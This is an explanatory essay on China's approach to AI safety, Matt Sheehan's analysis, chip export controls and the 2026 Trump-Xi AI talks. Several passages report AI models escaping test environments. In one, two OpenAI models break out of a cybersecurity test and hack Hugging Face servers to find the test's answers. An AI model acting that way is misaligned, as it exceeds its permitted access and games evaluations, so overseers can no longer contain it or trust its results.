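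Officials have begun to act on this worry, though cautiously. A 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy called for assessments of AI's risks to employment. A few months later, a national standard gave companies guidance on doing these assessments but did not make them compulsory. In a case that Beijing's labor bureau publicized, an arbitrator ruled that an employer could not fire someone simply because AI could do the job. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see such rulings as a way to gain time. Regulators may tighten these vague requirements later, as they did with labels for AI-generated content, so the lack of a strict rule soon after a new concern appears is weak evidence that they are indifferent to it.

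### Xi's speech and the *Qiushi* warning

In July 2026, Xi attended Shanghai's World AI Conference in person for the first time and gave what Sheehan calls his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. He said that AI must always remain under human control and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. Near the end, he quoted an old saying about adapting to circumstances, then spoke of constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control". The phrase struck Sheehan because Xi had aimed much of the speech at developing countries and foreign businesses. Sheehan tentatively took the saying to mean that China would change its approach if the technology required it.

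He urged caution about the rest. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with objectionable content, so Xi may not have meant runaway AI when he asked for emergency response systems. Even "loss of control" could be meant in its industrial sense. The speech may matter most for people lower down, because a scientist applying for a grant or an official arguing for a new rule can now quote Xi.

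A week later, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary by Zhong Yan on the website of *Qiushi*, the party's leading theoretical journal, made the meaning clear. Zhong described how two OpenAI models had escaped from a restricted cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test. Zhong compared them to a student who runs out of an exam to search the teachers' office for the answers. After citing scientists on both sides of the debate, Zhong concluded that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. The incident also suited the party politically, and Zhong blamed it on America's market-led approach to AI.

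The printed journal went further on November 16, when an author writing as Qing Yuan stated in *Qiushi*'s *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing wrote that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning in a shorter article eleven days later. According to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

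The warning about a threat to human survival is clearly not about censorship, but it takes up one sentence of a long article that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and American export controls. Qing asked for international cooperation and did not propose slowing AI development.

### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

Two months earlier, Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, had proposed exactly that in an essay published on September 12. He called for pacing and argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on Chinese "distillation" (training one model on the outputs of another). China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Four days after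 the essay appeared, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that officials were mostly responding to what Amodei had written about China and barely addressed pacing itself. Events that summer support this reading. In June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media gave these statements some coverage, but the government did not officially respond. But Amodei's essay also contained a more developed plan, which might have drawn a reply even without his comments on China. His name alone did not make Chinese readers hostile. AI Frontiers' *Chinese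 Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential WeChat account had summarized his January essay on AI risk faithfully and earnestly.

Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found that skepticism was more common than ruling out a slowdown for geopolitical reasons. Skeptics doubt Amodei's motives or think his plan is unworkable, so a different proposal from someone else might persuade them. Some influential policy advisers told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response. But Sheehan and Zhuang say clearly that the wider Chinese technical and policy community does not support pacing.

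The distinction is useful, but the advisers who showed interest are unnamed, and Gao Wen, the prominent scientist whose 2021 paper opens Sheehan's case, has since taken the opposite position in public. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2 that "development is paramount." He opposed restrictions that would hold AI back "because of one concern or another" and wanted regulation to make systems trustworthy instead. He may not have changed his mind about the danger. In 2024 he described AGI as a distant possibility, so he could believe that self-improving AI would be disastrous but is too remote to justify slowing down now. Still, his remarks show that a Chinese scientist can oppose a slowdown for reasons that have little to do with how Americans talk about China.

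Sheehan told Thompson that Americans tend to treat every incident or breakthrough as a sign of whether AGI is close. He said China's leaders see AI mainly as a tool for improving many industries and don't judge new evidence by whether it shows AGI is close. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026) reported that Xi repeated during his September visit to Washington that AI must stay under human control, but that neither government agreed to slow down.

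### Do China and the West mean the same thing by safety?

In a July 2025 article for the China Media Project, Alex Colville, who had interviewed Sheehan in 2024, named him among Western observers who believed that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Colville argued that the two still differed fundamentally. His main evidence was a set of CAC standards from March 2025, which require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write sample test questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

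Colville also pointed out that 17 Chinese companies had signed a voluntary AI safety pledge in December 2024 and 10 of them had helped with these standards. Singer had cited the pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" with Western developers. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Two replied only with assurances about the government's support for ethnic cultures. The third named some programs but also promoted the government's own work.

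The chatbot tests are good evidence of censorship, which Sheehan has never disputed. They don't show whether the same companies also worry about losing control of their models, since a developer can both censor a chatbot and test it for dangerous abilities. Sheehan's claim was also narrower than full convergence. He told Colville in 2024 that there was an "emerging area" in which Chinese and Western scientists might be talking about the same thing, while the CAC went on testing models intensively for unacceptable content. The *Qiushi* articles, which appeared after Colville's critique, strengthen Sheehan's case about official language. Research at Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories also strengthens his case, although it reveals more about scientists' concerns than about the party's.

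Colville's objection is much stronger when applied to the rules that regulators enforce. A company must pass the CAC's political tests before releasing a model to the Chinese public. By contrast, two years after the Third Plenum, Sheehan himself said that technical and policy work on testing for loss of control was still at a relatively early stage.

China could narrow this gap without building a new institution. The CAC already tests models before it registers them, and Sheehan suggested in 2024 that regulators could also require developers to test for the dangers China's safety laboratories study. If the CAC refused to register a model for giving useful advice on chemical weapons or evading its operators' control, that would be far better evidence of official concern than another speech. A written requirement alone would be less convincing because, as Sheehan told Colville, Chinese regulators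 tend to "throw a lot down on paper" and then enforce it selectively.

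## What does Sheehan think the United States should do?

Sheehan thinks the United States can learn from how China writes and enforces its AI rules, though he doesn't want it to copy the rules themselves, many of which serve censorship. He also thinks competition with China is a poor reason to leave AI unregulated at home. He wants Washington to talk to Beijing about AI safety without offering advanced chips in return.

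### Regulation and the race with China

In May 2026, Donald Trump cancelled an executive order on AI hours before the signing ceremony. It would have created a voluntary program for the government to test powerful new models ninety days before their release. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On June 2 he signed a slimmer version that shortened the ninety days to thirty. The order was largely a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software.

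Sheehan replied the next day that China had largely caught up with the United States during four years in which it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations. He concluded that a country can regulate AI and still compete, but added that the rules had not caused China to catch up. He thinks government policy matters far less than access to capital, research talent and computing power. He thought American companies had regained some of their advantage in the previous year because they had much more money and computing power than their Chinese rivals.

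This works as an answer to Trump, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a country that regulates AI must fall behind. But the example doesn't show that China's rules did little harm, given the early delays and the companies that gave up on generative AI. Nobody knows what those companies would have built, or whether China would have caught up sooner without the rules. DeepSeek and the other famous successes are the companies that got through. Seven weeks later Sheehan wrote, more carefully, that China had regulated AI without "dramatically" slowing innovation, which still allows for a substantial slowdown.

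The timing gives him some further support. The gap between the two countries narrowed and then, by his account, began to widen again, while the same Chinese rules stayed in force. The rules can't easily explain both changes, and computing power probably explains the second. However, Chinese regulators also sped up their approvals over those years, so the burden of the rules did not stay constant.

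A harder problem is that China was catching up, while the United States is trying to stay ahead. If Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, as Chorzempa suggested, a company could still draw on American methods while it waited months for approval. An American company that waited as long might lose its lead. Sheehan's best answer is that Trump's order asked for voluntary tests, whereas China's are compulsory and much more extensive. It would be surprising if the lighter tests ruined American companies when the heavier ones did not ruin Chinese companies. This is a good argument for the order, but it wouldn't justify an American system as demanding as China's, and Sheehan doesn't propose one.

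Sheehan has also described a drawback of regulation that his June article leaves out. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast conversation from May 2026, he said that Chinese laboratories' testing for extreme risks was "nowhere near" the American level. He attributed this partly to regulation, saying that Chinese companies must already run so many tests that they don't add voluntary ones, while American companies have had few legal obligations and put their effort into voluntary testing. If he is right, badly aimed rules can crowd out safety work even when they don't harm competitiveness. But the fast-follower explanation would also account for the difference, and he offered no evidence favoring one explanation over the other.

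Sheehan most wants Washington to build the kind of experience China's regulators have gained. When China's internet regulators began meeting companies to discuss algorithms in 2022, they knew little about how the technology worked. After years of designing tests and reviewing the results, they understood it much better, and Sheehan says enforcement became more reasonable. The closest American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose technical staff have tested models for security risks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Sheehan wants the government to expand this work. He also favors rules that let outsiders verify what companies claim about their models, though he accepts that many other proposals would only create a lot of paperwork for companies. But he doesn't specify in his article which tests should be compulsory or what should happen when a model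 fails one, and American companies and regulators are most likely to disagree about those questions.

### The bet on chips

Computing power also matters for Sheehan's second subject. In October 2022, the Biden administration greatly extended its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, Sheehan (2022) explained that the restrictions targeted several points along the supply chain.

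Anyone selling advanced chips to a customer in China now needed a license, which officials would normally refuse. This also applied to foreign factories that used American technology, as nearly all did. The administration also banned the sale to China of American machines for making advanced chips. Washington had used both methods before against particular companies, such as Huawei. The new rules added a ban on many components that Chinese toolmakers would need to build such machines themselves, including precision lasers and mirrors. They also required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese companies make advanced chips. This did immediate damage, because many chipmaking machines need servicing every couple of days and the American companies that serviced them had to stop.

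The components and the engineers mattered because of an old dispute that Sheehan describes as capabilities versus leverage. Supporters of a broad ban wanted to limit what China could do now. They pointed out that the Chinese military had been buying advanced AI chips through shell companies despite existing restrictions. Opponents worried about the longer term. Chip designers, factories and toolmakers improve by giving each other feedback on their products. As long as the best Chinese designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, they had little reason to work with weaker factories at home, and those factories preferred foreign machines to Chinese ones. Selling to China therefore kept it dependent, they argued, and a ban would force its companies to work with each other.

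The Biden administration was betting that Chinese companies would finally cooperate but would still be unable to catch up without foreign components and experienced engineers. Sheehan had been among the analysts who warned against this strategy. In the article he called those concerns legitimate but very uncertain. For the first one to three years he expected a "truly devastating" effect on China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. After four to ten years he thought China would probably find other sources of machines and components, mostly because companies in Europe and Asia would remove the American parts from their products. When Washington restricted satellite exports, he noted, America's share of the market fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent ten years later. Beyond ten years, he thought Chinese industry might emerge strong and free of American control.

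Four years later, his short-term forecast looks half right. He wrote in July 2026 that the controls had left Chinese researchers with far less computing power, and he attributes American companies' recent gains to their advantage in computing. But in 2022 he had also said that the rules largely deprived China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that he had overstated this. He had not discussed in his article how far better engineering could make up for missing chips. By May 2026, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, was discussing a Chinese version of Mythos as possibly only nine months away.

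There is less evidence about Chinese chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best China could buy under license. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that China had ordered few of them because it was building its own chips, in which it was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, so his estimate deserves some caution.

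Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, said in the ChinaTalk conversation that Chinese laboratories wanted to order Nvidia's chips but that Chinese regulators were stopping them. Beijing feared giving Washington leverage. This is close to what opponents of a broad ban had predicted. Once the United States had shown that it would cut off supply, China became reluctant to depend on it again, even though this somewhat hurt its own AI companies. China's shortage of computing power is therefore partly due to its own regulators, not only to the US controls.

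The original controls also had a large gap, because Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad from chips they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule against this on November 15. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers now need a license to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials saw a risk that buyers there would pass them on.

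Supporters of the controls, including Amodei, want to tighten them because they think America's lead depends on them. Sheehan's own account of why American companies pulled ahead again gives these supporters a fairly strong argument. Opponents mainly fear an independent Chinese chip industry, which even Sheehan expects would take many years to develop. In 2022, some industry insiders estimated that building a factory outside the United States that was free of American restrictions would take four to six years, or until 2026 to 2028. Whether such factories appear and sell to China would be better evidence about the bet on controls than the quality of the latest Chinese chatbot.

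### AI safety in parallel

China has tried to get the export controls lifted through talks on AI safety. The two governments' first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks. The Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted to discuss the export controls, according to Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*.

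In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce the risks of its own AI because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be domestic. Talks would help each side build safer systems and learn what precautions the other was taking, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

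The governments would warn each other about new threats and share methods for detecting and reducing dangerous abilities. Sheehan is most interested in tests of, for example, whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control. Officials would handle the sensitive subjects, and academics and other private experts could discuss the rest in unofficial meetings. American laboratories have more experience with such tests, but Chinese ones could contribute too. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's.

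A good test for a dangerous ability can also help someone build it, so Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even America's adversaries to use it. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure safety on a single scale. The ratio also isn't enough by itself, because a 2 percent improvement in writing code matters much less than a small improvement in designing viruses. Singer proposes more practical limits. He would not let either side explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data, or share the specialized biological knowledge that goes into them. Where technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan would discuss general approaches to testing instead.

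It is also unclear which dangers both governments would want to discuss. In the ChinaTalk conversation, Sheehan offered what he called a "half-baked take" that China worries less than America about foreign terrorists using AI to make weapons, because it doesn't see itself as their target. Gewirtz and Schneider both told him it was a bad take. Gewirtz thought the party was intensely paranoid about outside threats but had been less convinced that AI made such weapons easier to build. Better evidence from testing could change Chinese minds if Gewirtz is right, but if Sheehan is, tests for loss of control may be a better place to start than tests for pathogens.

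Sheehan argues that none of this requires trust. American officials should not simply believe their Chinese counterparts' claims to take a risk seriously. But in a long technical conversation, they can often tell whether the other side has really thought about a danger and worked on safeguards. Sheehan uses much the same test in his own interviews, and it has the same weakness in both settings, because understanding a danger doesn't guarantee action. He concedes this and would combine what officials learn with an analysis of China's interests.

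He also hopes that the race will be less reckless if the two countries know more about each other, since leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume the worst. This is plausible, but information could also have the opposite effect. Sheehan reports that Chinese laboratories test much less for extreme risks than American ones do, and an American official who learned this in detail might become more anxious.

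If China offers to do more on safety in exchange for looser export controls, Sheehan thinks the United States should refuse. Making advanced AI safe is a difficult problem that keeps changing, and he doesn't believe a government will make real progress on it as a half-hearted concession to another country. He doesn't mention it, but the United States also could not easily take back the chips if China's safety work turned out to be superficial. Singer also rejects "chips for safety", as do MacCarthy and Schonander (2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they call for a modest technical exchange that leaves out export controls.

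Some people want to go much further. Sheehan mentions proposals for an AI counterpart to the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, and the Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted red lines that no developer would cross. The disagreement depends largely on which danger people have in mind. A country that tests its models for help with bioweapons protects itself even if its rival does nothing, so self-interest may be enough to motivate testing. But a country that slows down alone makes the whole sacrifice and may lose its lead, as Amodei recognized. Safety in parallel offers no real answer to this problem. Sheehan accepts that his approach might not be enough, and says both countries would then have to adapt quickly.

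Others doubt that talks are worth having at all. Geneva is a good reason for doubt, and Singer says that some former American officials share it. According to Gewirtz, Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety before Mythos. But Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that other former officials valued talks for what they could reveal about China's progress and weaknesses. That benefit is a better reply to skeptics than any hope of an agreement, because it doesn't depend on China's good faith.

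### What the 2026 summits produced

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Sheehan had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain or a hotline from the first meeting, in Beijing from May 13 to 15. He thought the Americans were the ones pressing to put AI on the agenda. He wanted officials to focus on regular technical conversations about testing. The leaders agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed a few days later.

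The first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that it was part of the two countries' eighth round of trade talks. This makes Sheehan's advice harder to follow, because the officials who discuss AI safety are meeting alongside colleagues who bargain over tariffs, and the two governments already make concessions over chips for other reasons. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes how, as tensions eased, Washington loosened its controls on the H200 chip and China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports.

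During the state visit, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, the hotline that Sheehan had doubted. They gave few details about it. Their announcements differed slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

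In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Jeffrey Prescott (2026), a colleague of Sheehan's at Carnegie, was scathing about the visit. He wrote that the channel might amount to Bessent and a Chinese vice premier agreeing to answer their phones in a crisis. He noted that American AI executives had attended a lavish dinner for Xi in the same week that OpenAI disclosed that another model had escaped its test environment. Days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. Prescott thought some kind of understanding, even in parallel, could reduce the danger, and that the leaders had wasted their chance.

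By November, the planned agenda had moved closer to what Sheehan wanted. In a November 10 speech, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The November round was still due then, and it is unclear whether it took place.

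At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety, and Trump again opposed global rules. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement. This is the closest the summits came to a shared limit on AI, although Bessent described no way to check that either side complies. It also doesn't address how companies should test the models they build. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the trade truce still to be settled.
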